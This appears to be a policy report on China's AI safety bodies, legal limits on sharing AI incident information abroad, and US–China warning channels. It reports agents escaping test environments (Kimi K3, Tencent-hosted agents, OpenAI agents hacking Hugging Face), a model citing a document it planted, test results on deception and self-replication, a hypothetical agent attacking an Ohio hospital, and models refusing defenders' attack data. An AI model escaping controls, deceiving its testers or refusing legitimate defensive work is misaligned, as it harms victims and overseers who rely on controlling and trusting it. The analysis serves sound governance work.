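By July 2026 CnAISDA was more active. It organised an evening workshop in Shanghai for more than 70 people, including members of British and American delegations and science officials from foreign embassies. Speakers presented work on safety benchmarks and on a scale for rating how well an organisation manages AI safety. In its account, the institute describes CnAISDA as "representing China", but does not say which ministry supervises it or what it is allowed to agree to.

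### CnAISDA and AISI compared

| | CnAISDA | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Network of existing institutions; exact tie to the government unclear | Part of a government department, without a law of its own |
| Budget | None of its own in 2025 | £50 million a year at its founding, about $68 million |
| Staff | None of its own in 2025 | More than 100 full-time in 2025 |
| Access to models before release | None known; several members test models | Voluntary access from some leading developers |
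| Power to commit the government | None known | None of its own, but it answers to a minister who can sign |

AISI has less formal power than its size suggests. No British law obliges a company to hand over a model before release. AISI and its American counterpart were able to test a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024 because Anthropic agreed.

AISI also relies on others to sign agreements. In April 2024 the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed an agreement for their institutes to develop tests together. AISI was part of Donelan's department, so its staff could take a proposal to her. A foreign official who reaches an understanding with CnAISDA can't tell which Chinese minister it would go to.

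China's choice of a network doesn't by itself explain this. France also built its institute out of existing organisations, but two government offices steer it, one of them the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security. China could keep all eight founders and have government offices steer the network.

Several CnAISDA members test AI models. Singer and colleagues say that CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI check for risks ranging from damage to China's image to help with dangerous chemicals, though the quality of the work is sometimes unclear. If Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices goes ahead, staff at these three bodies would be best placed to explain Chinese methods to CAISI, the American testing centre. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, while none of the three Chinese bodies has a published mandate to speak for the state.

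Foreigners can also mistake one Chinese institute for another. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance calls itself Beijing-AISI, but it serves the city rather than the national government. Its researchers published their own set of frontier risk tests in *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Its director, Zeng Yi, also helps lead CnAISDA.

In November 2026 Zeng appeared in a third role, as co-leader of a World Internet Conference report with the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) had contributors from CAICT, Tsinghua and many companies, but it says its conclusions "do not represent the position of any individual, institution or country". Zeng's views are informative in all three roles, but none of the roles makes them Chinese policy.

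### Who answers, who approves and who signs

Three parts of the Chinese government put forward international AI projects around the Shanghai conference in July 2026. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the founding agreement of WAICO, the cooperation body China had proposed, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). DigiChina's *Forum: Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* (2026) notes that the Cyberspace Administration of China issued an initiative on governing AI agents, and the National Development and Reform Commission issued a plan for cooperation on AI development.

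Arguments about AI safety also support the work of other ministries, each with its own interests. In October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology jointly published draft export controls on advanced AI (CNews, *Китай ограничит вывоз технологий*, 2026). The Commerce Ministry justified them partly by the need to keep AI under human control (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026).

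| Agency | What a foreign partner might need from it |
|---|---|
| Foreign Ministry | A signature on an international agreement |
| CAC | An order to a company that offers AI services to the public |
| NDRC | New legislation obliging developers to report incidents |
| MIIT | Industry standards, and testers from CAICT |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Support for joint research |
| Commerce Ministry | Permission to export restricted technology, and a place on the agenda of the US dialogue |

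An incident in August 2026 shows why the division matters. Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the controls of an AISI test environment, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). If AISI wanted to write to someone in China about it, Moonshot could change the model and CnAISDA could discuss the test. If Moonshot did nothing, AISI would need a regulator. The CAC is the obvious choice, but it might reasonably pass the letter to MIIT or the Foreign Ministry, because the letter would concern the behaviour of a downloadable model in Britain, not a service for the Chinese public.

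Arranging a visit could be slow for similar reasons. Tsinghua belongs to the Ministry of Education, CAICT to MIIT, and the Institute of Automation to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Staff at these institutions normally need approval for official trips abroad. A CnAISDA delegation could therefore need permission from several bodies, and one refusal might keep the person who ran the test from going. Bringing unpublished results would raise separate questions of secrecy and data law.

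The clearest limit is that CnAISDA cannot sign international agreements for China. China's 1990 treaty law lets the state, the government and individual government departments conclude agreements with foreign countries, and CnAISDA is none of these. Its members can sign research agreements, as universities everywhere do, but those would not oblige DeepSeek or the CAC to do anything.

The official who leads for China also changes from forum to forum. A science vice-minister represented China at Bletchley, the foreign minister signed for WAICO, and a vice-premier responsible for trade runs the dialogue with Washington. Foreign officials who know one Chinese team may have to start again with another. Chinese officials face a milder version of this problem in Washington, where the Treasury leads the dialogue and the Commerce Department does the testing.

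A warning channel would most need a clear contact, because its staff can't spend a week finding the right ministry. Triolo told VOA that the technical staff could work in existing safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. CnAISDA has suitable experts but nobody on night duty. China's national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT, seems better suited because it already handles cyber incidents. It also wrote version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework with a national standards committee, according to the references in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

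CNCERT could also draw on existing reporting rules. Since November 2025, Chinese network operators have had to report serious cyber incidents to the authorities within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure. But the rules are mainly about harm to China. If an AI agent left a company in Hangzhou and damaged only a port in California, the company might conclude that it did not have to report the incident.

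The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing information about near misses.

### How far frontier risks are a priority

The CAC has described loss of control over AI in official guidance since September 2024. Version 1.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, issued under the CAC's direction, said nobody could rule out that a future AI system might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0, a year later, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control. It also covered the danger that AI would spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Both versions are guidance and do not legally bind companies.

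Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research centre, told DigiChina that Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech in Shanghai contained his first known reference to loss of control of AI in particular. She doubted that Chinese leaders meant exactly what Western safety researchers mean by the term. In Chinese policy, "control" can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

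Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, sees a real change in China's stance on AI safety. She told DigiChina that Chinese leaders used to mention safety near the end of their speeches, and that officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem when Chinese models were weak. As the models approached the frontier, officials had more to gain from appearing responsible. Lu left open whether action would follow, and noted that China still placed only modest requirements on the models themselves.

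Binding law has moved more slowly than speeches. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, directs the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical rules and strengthen risk monitoring. It does not require frontier models to pass any test.

China also has no general AI law. The State Council put one on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it off the plan for 2025. On 31 July 2026 the NDRC promised to speed up work on the law, according to IT Home's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026).

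On 3 November, NDRC official Wang Ruomeng gave more detail, saying China was preparing legislation and safety standards covering AI from development to use, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI* (2026). He said developers and operators should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. If that became a legal duty, it would give China the domestic reporting system that a US–China warning channel needs. But Wang also promised transition periods and room for companies to experiment, and said the government would keep encouraging open AI development under the five-year plan that runs to 2030.

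These documents suggest that frontier risk matters more to Beijing than it did in 2024 but still ranks below growth. The Carnegie researchers reached a similar conclusion in 2025. They thought the government had backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in international discussions. Xi's later speeches make that explanation less complete, though not wrong. His government would show that it gave frontier risk a higher priority if it gave something up for safety, such as by delaying an important Chinese model.

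### Two kinds of safety rule

China already regulates AI more tightly than many countries do, but its rules mostly address risks other than frontier ones. Companies that want to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first assess it and register with the authorities. Under the main technical standard, they need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. Most of the listed risks concern political content, discrimination, business misconduct and personal rights, so a model could pass and still be able to help an attacker break into a power station.

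Newer proposals cover other social harms. AsiaOne's *China releases draft cyberbullying law covering AI-enabled abuse* (2026) described a bill that the CAC published in July. In December MIIT proposed a mandatory standard to stop humanoid robots from making users emotionally dependent, according to Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). Such rules may protect people, but they give foreign governments little to negotiate about, because cyberbullying and emotional dependence on robots in China don't endanger people abroad.

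The rules on AI agents come closer to the dangers discussed in international talks. In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT jointly named "operational loss of control" as a security risk. According to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* (2026), the three bodies told developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. In September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for special vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems.

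Wang Lihong's warning could describe the OpenAI incident or Kimi K3's behaviour in the AISI test. It is much closer to Western safety concerns than a rule about political speech would be. But developers can't test a model against a warning, so the new standard will need to specify which attacks to simulate, how much freedom the agent gets and what result counts as failure.

The content rules could still prove useful because they let regulators make demands of a company before public release. Beijing could add a mandatory test of hacking or weapons knowledge to the existing procedure, whereas Britain would have to pass a law or keep relying on companies to volunteer. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected Xi's speech to lead to more testing of capabilities before release. A Chinese body with access to those tests would be a more useful partner for AISI than CnAISDA is now.

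This would not cover models that companies use only internally or release for download without offering a public service. An agent can also escape during development, months before a company applies to launch a chatbot.

### What Chinese developers do

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium under MIIT's guidance. The commitments largely followed the promises that developers from several countries had made in Seoul that May. The Seoul signatories agreed to publish frameworks setting out how much risk would be too much and what they would do as a model approached that limit.

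Companies renewed the voluntary Chinese commitments under CnAISDA's name in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. DeepSeek, China's best-known AI laboratory, did not sign that time. AI Frontiers does not give a reason, but CnAISDA evidently could not make the company sign.

Three Chinese companies had also signed the Seoul commitments. Z.ai signed in 2024, and 01.AI and MiniMax signed around the time of the Paris summit. AI Frontiers reported that none had fulfilled the commitments by October 2025. Foreign companies' record was patchy too. The Chinese count is more than a year old and covers only those three companies, so it can't show how many leading firms publish frontier evaluations today.

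The most detailed Chinese evaluation came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is state-backed. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety group, published a framework for managing frontier risks and used it to test Chinese and foreign models. Under the framework, a model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a more restricted release. If it crosses the red line, the developer should suspend its development or deployment.

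| Area tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Hacking | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Autonomous AI research | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Deception and scheming | Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line |
| Persuasion | Most models crossed the yellow line |
| Biology and chemistry | Testers could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line |

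The laboratory also tested for collusion between agents, and no model crossed a red line in any of the seven areas. The models tested date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. The finding on hacking in particular is out of date, because both Chinese and American models got better at hacking so quickly in 2026.

The testing methods may matter more for talks than the scores do. The Shanghai testers used AISI's Inspect software and examined many of the same dangers as British and American testers, so the two sides could compare how they measure deception without first designing a common test. But the laboratory can't make Moonshot or DeepSeek respect its red lines.

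Staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and MiniMax contributed to the World Internet Conference report, but its list of contributors does not include DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai. Their absence from one report proves little about their private work on safety. It does mean that foreign officials can't assume a Chinese expert group represents all the important developers.

### Why a loose network may suit China

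Supporters of the present arrangement can say that CnAISDA is useful because it does not speak officially. If a vice-minister told foreign colleagues that China should test every frontier model for weapons knowledge, other ministries might object and journalists would report a new Chinese position. As a professor, Xue Lan can make the same suggestion, and if officials in Beijing dislike it, the government has no statement to withdraw.

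Singer and colleagues describe academics as an important route for ideas into Chinese policy. The company commitments are some evidence that it works, since Chinese organisers adapted the Seoul text within seven months. The Carnegie researchers also thought CnAISDA's leaders might have influenced Xi's language on risk. That is harder to establish, because Chinese leaders had other reasons to worry about AI and do not publish the advice they receive.

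Groups outside CnAISDA can also take an informal approach. In October 2026, staff from Concordia AI briefed OpenAI employees in San Francisco on Chinese safety work. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* that the hosts wanted to know whether China would slow down if the United States agreed to. Concordia could explain how Chinese researchers see the question, but only the Chinese leadership could answer it.

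The argument for informality is strong while experts are still working out how to test for a risk, but much weaker once they have a test and someone has to make developers use it. For a warning about an escaped AI agent, informality is a disadvantage from the start, because an American duty officer would need to know that a caller from Beijing had the authority to say the agent's attack was an accident. The Chinese government could meet both needs by keeping CnAISDA as a place for discussion and giving the urgent work to an official body.

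### Signs of real authority

The planned AI legislation is the most likely source of change. If it requires developers to report dangerous incidents, it will also need a clause on who receives the reports. Naming CNCERT or a new office would let foreign governments know which body to contact and would oblige Chinese companies to report to it. If the clause instead requires companies to inform "the relevant departments", a common phrase in Chinese law, it will remain unclear which body is responsible.

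A budget and job advertisements for CnAISDA would show that the government wanted it to do more than represent China at conferences. But to oblige a company to cooperate, the network or one of its members would need the right to examine models before release, including those that never become public chatbots, and a regulator willing to act on the findings.

Beijing might keep such action secret, but some effects would be hard to hide. A leading company might postpone a model's release and cite a test of the model's hacking or weapons capabilities. Or AISI might tell a Chinese institute about another escape like Kimi K3's, and the developer might publish a corrected version within weeks on a regulator's orders.

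## What Chinese researchers and companies may share abroad

Chinese researchers and companies publish a great deal about AI safety, and no published Chinese rule explicitly makes an AI failure a secret. Telling a foreigner privately about an unpublished failure is riskier, because broad laws on secrecy, espionage and data let officials decide after the fact that a disclosure was illegal. Officials also restrict foreign travel under unpublished rules. Scientists can often work within these limits when they write a paper, because a paper can wait for approval, but a warning about an escaped AI agent would be too urgent to wait.

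### Who may travel

In 2025 Chinese officials mostly gave advice rather than orders. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States but had not banned such trips. According to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*, the officials feared data leaks, technology theft and foreign recruiters. The Information, an American technology news site, reported in March 2025 that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports.

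By May 2026, advice had become a requirement for some people doing advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. They needed official approval before going abroad, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials chose them for their importance to the country as well as their rank or employer. In September, The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. Both reports rely on unnamed people, and neither establishes how many employees need approval.

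A separate, public rule, State Council Order 841, took effect on 15 September 2026. Article 4 lets the Commerce Ministry and other central authorities stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they have broken rules on export control or technology transfer in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Article 6 requires officials to explain a ban in writing unless doing so might affect national security or a criminal investigation. Xinhua's *国务院关于出境入境管理的规定* (2026) contains the full text. National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* notes that the order sets no maximum length for these bans and that officials had issued no guidance on how they would apply it.

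Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) says State Council Order No. 841 gives the authorities wider power to arbitrarily bar people from travelling. A Chinese law firm reads the order more narrowly in Mondaq's *In-Depth Analysis Of State Council Order No. 841* (2026), saying that a person must have committed a violation and that an occupation or employer is not enough. The wording of Article 4 supports the firm, but the approval system that Bloomberg described applies to people because of their importance to the industry. An engineer who has broken no rule may therefore still need permission to attend a workshop in London.

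Chinese authorities have also stopped people from leaving the country without using the new order. In March 2026 they barred the co-founders of Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved to Singapore, from leaving while investigating the company's sale to Meta.

Order 841 also affects ordinary visits. It makes anyone who writes an invitation letter responsible for its accuracy, and lets immigration officers ask travellers for documents and electronic data to check the purpose of their trip. A Chinese tester carrying unpublished results to a foreign safety institute could be asked to show them at the border.

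These limits don't stop every trip. Concordia AI, which doesn't build frontier models, visited OpenAI in October. The strictest limits fall on the people who build those models, and they are often the only ones who know how a model failed before its release.

Moving the meeting to Beijing creates a problem for the Americans. The U.S. State Department's *Travel advisory* (2026) of 19 October tells citizens to exercise increased caution in mainland China, the second of four advisory levels. It warns that even routine business or research can put them at risk under security and data laws. An earlier version mentioned Americans who had faced prosecution for academic research or for using publicly available material. A meeting in Singapore would remove that risk for the Americans, but the Chinese engineers would still need approval to go.

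### Secrecy, espionage and data

| Rule | In force since | What it restricts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law on foreign non-governmental organisations | January 2017 | Activities in China by foreign non-profits that have neither registered nor filed them with the police | Exchanges between universities or scientific institutes, under separate rules |
| Data Security Law | September 2021 | Giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcers without approval | Many transfers to other recipients, unless the data count as "important" |
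| Rules on software vulnerabilities | September 2021 | Giving foreigners details of unpublished flaws | Telling the maker of the product |
| Counter-Espionage Law (revised) | July 2023 | Illegally giving foreigners secrets, intelligence or other material on national security and interests | No stated exemption for research |
| State Secrets Law (revised) | May 2024 | Disclosing state secrets, including scientific and technical ones | Material that is neither a state secret nor a "work secret" |

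The espionage law is the hardest to plan around. Its definition of espionage centred on state secrets and intelligence until a 2023 revision added other documents, data, materials and items "related to national security and interests". The law does not define those interests. Espionage still requires a foreign party who carries out the act, directs it or colludes in it. A foreign colleague who asks for the log of a failed test could count as that party if an official considered the log important enough.

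Suppose a researcher in Shanghai has an unpublished log in which a model copies itself to another server. She can probably describe the behaviour in a journal article once her institute approves it. If she emails the log to a friend at AISI, someone could later decide that it concerned national security. Officials would probably not prosecute her, but she has little reason to take the risk.

The State Secrets Law also requires public bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but would do some harm if disclosed. A test result from CAICT, which belongs to the industry ministry, could be a work secret even if nobody had classified it. Soon after China passed the revised espionage law, an American travel advisory quoted by the Daily Herald warned that Chinese authorities appeared to have wide discretion over what counted as a state secret.

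Data rules have become easier for researchers. In March 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) let organisations export data from academic cooperation without a security assessment, provided it contained no personal information or "important data". Organisations don't have to treat data as important for this purpose unless officials have told them it is or published a notice saying so. A joint test of an open model fits this exemption well, because it mostly produces prompts, answers and scores. The exemption does not override the espionage or secrecy laws.

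Under China's law on foreign organisations, a foreign charity that wants to run a safety workshop in Beijing must either register an office, with a Chinese state body as sponsor, or find an eligible Chinese partner to file the event with the police. Public institutions and registered social organisations can be partners, but private companies can't. The law doesn't cover meetings between two universities. Many Western groups that study frontier AI are charities, so they need a Chinese university or institute willing to take responsibility for them.

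### When a model failure counts as a software flaw

The 2021 rules on software vulnerabilities come closest to an outright ban on sharing technical information. The CAC, the industry ministry and the police ministry issued them together. A company that finds a flaw in its own product must report it to the industry ministry's platform within two days. Article 9 bars people and organisations that look for flaws and publish them from giving details of an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation or individual except the product's maker.

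An incident at Alibaba Cloud showed Chinese companies that, under this system, officials may penalize them for reporting a flaw abroad first and to Beijing late, even when both reports are legal. In November 2021 one of its engineers found a severe flaw in Log4j, a piece of open-source software used across the internet, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The rules allowed this because the foundation counted as the software's maker. But Alibaba Cloud did not promptly tell the industry ministry, which suspended the company for six months from a partnership for sharing information about cyber threats.

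The rules predate ChatGPT and do not mention AI models. They clearly cover a bug that lets an agent escape its test environment, because that is a software flaw. They might cover a prompt that reliably makes a commercial chatbot ignore its safeguards. They fit a model's tendency to deceive its testers much less well, because nobody can patch that tendency like a bug and it may exist without any attacker.

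A Chinese company could therefore probably tell AISI that its agent had lied to testers and tried to escape, but it could not safely identify the unpublished bug the agent had used unless AISI had made the software. The company might argue that Article 9 does not apply because it found the bug by accident, but a cautious lawyer wouldn't rely on that.

Foreign governments also worry that the Chinese state could exploit flaws reported under these rules. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that early reporting to the state had probably helped Chinese government hackers use flaws before anyone fixed them. If Washington received a warning about an escaped AI agent a week after Beijing did, American officials would wonder who had used the flaw in the meantime.

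### The duty to report at home

The 2025 rules on cybersecurity incidents require companies to report incidents to the Chinese authorities but have no provision on reporting them to foreigners. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) explains that the main duties already existed in the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The new rules set out how to grade incidents, whom to tell and how fast. They cover domestic and foreign companies that build or run networks in China, according to China Briefing's *Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules in Effect November 1* (2025).

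Companies have one to four hours to report cyber incidents, a range also given in Stratfor's *China* (2025). CADE's *China introduces strict one-hour deadline for reporting major cyber incidents* mentions a 30-minute limit, but it applies to authorities passing the most serious reports up to the national level.

DLA Piper (2025) translates the definition of an incident as an event that harms networks, systems or their data and has a negative impact "on the nation, society, and economy". Causes can include software defects as well as attacks. If an AI agent deletes a Chinese bank's records, that therefore counts as an incident, whether or not a person told it to. *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, likewise warns that a company whose agent runs code unexpectedly may have to follow the procedures for handling cyber incidents.

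A plain reading of the reporting rules leaves out near misses as well as accidents that do damage only abroad. If an agent tries to escape and fails, it has harmed no network, so Beijing may never hear of it. A regulator could argue that a break-in abroad harms the nation if it hurts relations with Washington. According to the regulator's explanation, published by Huanqiu as *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问*, the rules apply to operators of networks inside China, which includes a company whose agent causes damage elsewhere. But the explanation does not deal with harm abroad.

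### The American advisory and China's reply

On 30 November 2026 the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the US Trade Representative's office warned American companies that business in China had become riskier. They cited six State Council decrees issued since April. Tulsa Today's *Risk to Businesses in China* (2026), a reprint of the State Department's fact sheet, describes each of them, and three bear on safety exchanges:

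- Decree 835 lets Beijing punish companies for complying with some foreign laws. Chinese authorities used it in May and August to forbid cooperation with European Union investigations of Chinese companies.
- Decree 837 controls investment abroad and related transfers of technology and commercial data.
- Decree 841 is the order on exit and entry.

The US advisory emphasised risks to staff, including prosecution and bans on entering or leaving China for executives and their close relatives (The Straits Times, *US issues advisory saying China is riskier for business*). Foreigners seem to face a smaller risk from Decree 841 itself than some accounts suggest. Human Rights Watch reads Article 5 as allowing officials to stop blacklisted foreigners from leaving. Article 5 mentions refusing them travel documents or entry, "and other measures", which could include a ban on leaving but doesn't explicitly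 do so. The power to hold people for breaches of technology rules applies only to Chinese citizens.

China's Commerce Ministry replied on 1 December that the advisory smeared Chinese law and interfered in the country's internal affairs. According to HK01's *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白 對中國法規污蔑抹黑*, the ministry's spokesperson said the new provisions were defensive, drew on other countries' laws and targeted no particular state. The spokesperson added that companies operating legally had nothing to worry about, and accused Washington of double standards, citing American limits on renting computing power abroad, which the ministry believes aim to suppress Chinese AI.

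The ministry has a point about double standards, since American law treats explaining controlled technology to a Chinese visitor as an export. But its reassurance does little to help someone with an unpublished account of an AI failure, who can't tell in advance what officials will consider legal.

The advisory is not neutral evidence either. A former senior Trump administration official told The Straits Times that it was meant to gain leverage over critical minerals. The advisory imposed no sanctions, and Martin's *Trump admin warns on rising risks as China rules target supply chains* notes that it did not require companies to do anything. The Treasury, whose secretary leads the AI dialogue with China, did not sign it.

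### A hypothetical break-in, hour by hour

In a hypothetical case, a company in Shanghai is testing an AI agent. At 10 p.m. on a Friday in January, the agent escapes its test environment through an unpublished software flaw. It then uses a stolen password to enter the network of a hospital in Ohio, where it is 9 a.m.

At midnight Shanghai time, the hospital's security staff notice logins from a Chinese address. They disconnect the affected computers and call the FBI. The American government knows about the break-in before anyone in China does, and has good reason to suspect Chinese hackers.

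At 1 a.m. an engineer in Shanghai sees the unusual traffic, stops the agent and works out where it went. The engineer now knows that nobody ordered the attack, which is what the FBI most needs to hear. A private message to a friend at an American laboratory would be the quickest way to pass this on, but also the most dangerous for the engineer.

By 2 a.m. the company's managers are on the phone with a lawyer, who has to decide whether the 2025 rules apply when the damage is in Ohio. If they do, and the incident is serious enough, the company has until 5 a.m. to report it. The lawyer will probably advise reporting either way, because companies get into trouble only for reporting too late, as Alibaba Cloud did with the industry ministry. If the flaw is in a product the company makes, it must also report the flaw to that ministry within two days.

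The managers could write to the hospital too. The published rules don't clearly forbid a message giving the time of the intrusion, the addresses the agent used and the fact that the company has stopped it. They would have to leave out the flaw, and also any technical details of the agent, which might need a licence if China adopts the draft export controls on advanced AI that it published in October. The lawyer's safest advice is to send nothing until the regulator agrees.

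The report reaches the provincial cyberspace office at 5 a.m., which is 4 p.m. on Friday in Ohio. After that, the company is unlikely to contact the hospital on its own, and it may no longer be allowed to if officials classify their handling of the case.

On Saturday morning the report reaches the CAC in Beijing. The Chinese government can tell Washington anything, because the rules require only its own approval. But the incident channel is part of a dialogue led by trade officials, and neither government has publicly named an office to run it. The CAC has to find someone in the trade team or the Foreign Ministry with the authority to notify Washington. Those officials may ask whether admitting the incident would lead to sanctions on the company or reveal which chips it was using.

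Meanwhile the FBI has traced the intrusion to Shanghai and asks the company for its logs. The Data Security Law forbids the company to hand them over without approval, and Beijing might use Decree 835 to forbid any cooperation. Investigators in Ohio cannot tell from the company's silence whether it was behind the intrusion.

In this case the information probably reaches Beijing, because fear of punishment leads people to report it up the Chinese system. Nothing gives them a reason to share it with the United States. The information is most likely to stop moving between Saturday morning, when the ministries start asking who is responsible, and the moment an American official publicly blames China. After that, an honest explanation would sound like an excuse.

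### What does leave China

A real case in October 2026 went better. On 14 October, Swarmchasers, a group of AI safety researchers from several countries, reported that agents apparently running on Tencent's cloud service had left their test environment. The agents made 2,818 attempts to get data from Amap, a map service owned by Alibaba, between 28 September and 8 October, and most of the attempts failed. On 16 October, Tencent confirmed that models on its platform had browsed the web unexpectedly, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国AI代理被指首现“失控”行为 官方提守牢AI安全底线*. Tencent said that the models came from third parties and that it had found no sign of deliberate targeting or coordination.

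Tencent made its statement on X, a platform that China blocks, so Chinese law evidently doesn't prevent a company from discussing an AI incident with foreigners. But the target was Chinese, the damage was slight and outsiders had already published the facts. The case shows that a Chinese company can confirm a failure, but not whether one would be the first to reveal it.

Open-weight models let foreigners find some failures without anyone's permission. Because AISI could run Kimi K3 itself, it saw the model get around the controls of its test environment. Open-weight models can also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company found that leading American models refused to process the attack data because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Sing Tao Headline's *AI失控︱OpenAI旗下AI代理自行入侵初创公司 专家：网络安全响警钟* (2026) reported that Hugging Face instead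 ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so the attack data and any passwords did not have to leave the company.

Chinese groups also publish their assessments. At the Shanghai conference in July, Concordia AI presented a report on the risks of 47 frontier models from around the world. The report warned that models could find software flaws by themselves and that agents were spreading into the systems of banks and hospitals. HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路* (2026) reports that Tsinghua University released a framework for agent safety at the same conference, and that Jeff Wu, a research engineer at Anthropic, spoke about the risks of deploying agents. The Indian news agency IANS reported that a forum on escaped agents released an emergency response plan in front of UN officials and foreign companies.

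Foreign researchers can therefore learn a lot about released Chinese models and how Chinese experts think. They learn much less about the cases a warning channel is meant for: models still in training, near misses inside companies, and accidents whose victims don't know who attacked them.

### What American laboratories hold back

American companies also keep failures to themselves. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents for the first time, at least two of them from May. In one, a model put a document online and then cited it as a source for its own answer. The Standard's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* reported that the company promised to disclose such events more systematically, including ones that harmed nobody. But this is a company policy that OpenAI can change.

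The American government has mostly asked for openness. In October the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two security agencies published ten practices for handling AI incidents during training and testing. According to iXBT's *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), the agencies advise developers to notify everyone affected, inform the government when the law requires it, and disclose incidents publicly where appropriate. If an American AI agent broke into a Shanghai hospital's computers, its developer would be expected under this guidance to tell the hospital, but a company worried about lawsuits could still delay.

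The United States and China differ mainly in what happens to someone who shares information without permission. An OpenAI engineer who sent information to Shanghai without permission might lose a job and face a lawsuit, or prosecution if the message contained controlled technology. A Chinese engineer in the same position also risks an espionage case and a ban on leaving the country, possibly without learning why. American companies can therefore change their own secrecy rules more easily, as OpenAI did in September. A Chinese company that wanted to copy OpenAI's policy would first have to find out whether the state would allow it.

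### The exemption that would help most

Easing travel approvals would make workshops and joint tests much easier, but it would not help the hospital in Ohio. Extending the 2025 rules to cover harm abroad would help more, because Beijing would reliably hear about such accidents. However, Chinese companies already have strong reasons to tell Beijing about them and few reasons to tell the victim.

A narrow exemption for first warnings would make the largest difference. A company whose AI agent enters a foreign network could immediately send a short notice to the victim and a named contact in the victim's government, with a copy to its own regulator. The notice would not describe the security flaw. Chinese law would treat it as neither a secret nor a controlled export, and officials could not use it as grounds for an espionage case or an exit ban.

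China's 2021 rules already let people describe an unpublished flaw to a foreign product's maker, since only the maker can fix it. There is a similar case for warning a foreign victim of a runaway AI agent, because only the victim can disconnect the affected computers. The victim would also need less sensitive information than the maker does.

An exemption would help companies that would rather admit a mistake than have the FBI take them for state hackers, though a company that wanted to hide the accident could still do so. The CAC could not grant the full exemption, because a regulator's rule can't override the Counter-Espionage Law. The AI law that China is preparing could grant it if the drafters included a clause on warnings to foreigners.

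## Which international forums include China, and on what terms

China belongs to nearly every large international forum on AI but to almost none of the small ones where governments test models together. Chinese officials say the United States and its partners form closed groups to keep China out. Others say Beijing prefers forums that require little technical work. The two claims are hard to separate, because governments that write demanding texts seldom invite China, and forums open to every country seldom produce such texts.

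### The AI summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, over the objections of some Conservative politicians. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak argued that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, led the Chinese delegation. China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm and promised to cooperate to understand the risks, but set no tests or deadlines.

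On the second day Sunak brought together a smaller group of governments and leading AI companies, without China. They agreed that governments should help test the most advanced models before and after release. Britain also asked the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead an international report on the science of AI safety. China nominated Zeng Yi, later a leader of CnAISDA, to the report's advisory panel. China could therefore comment on the evidence about dangerous models but had no part in the testing plan.

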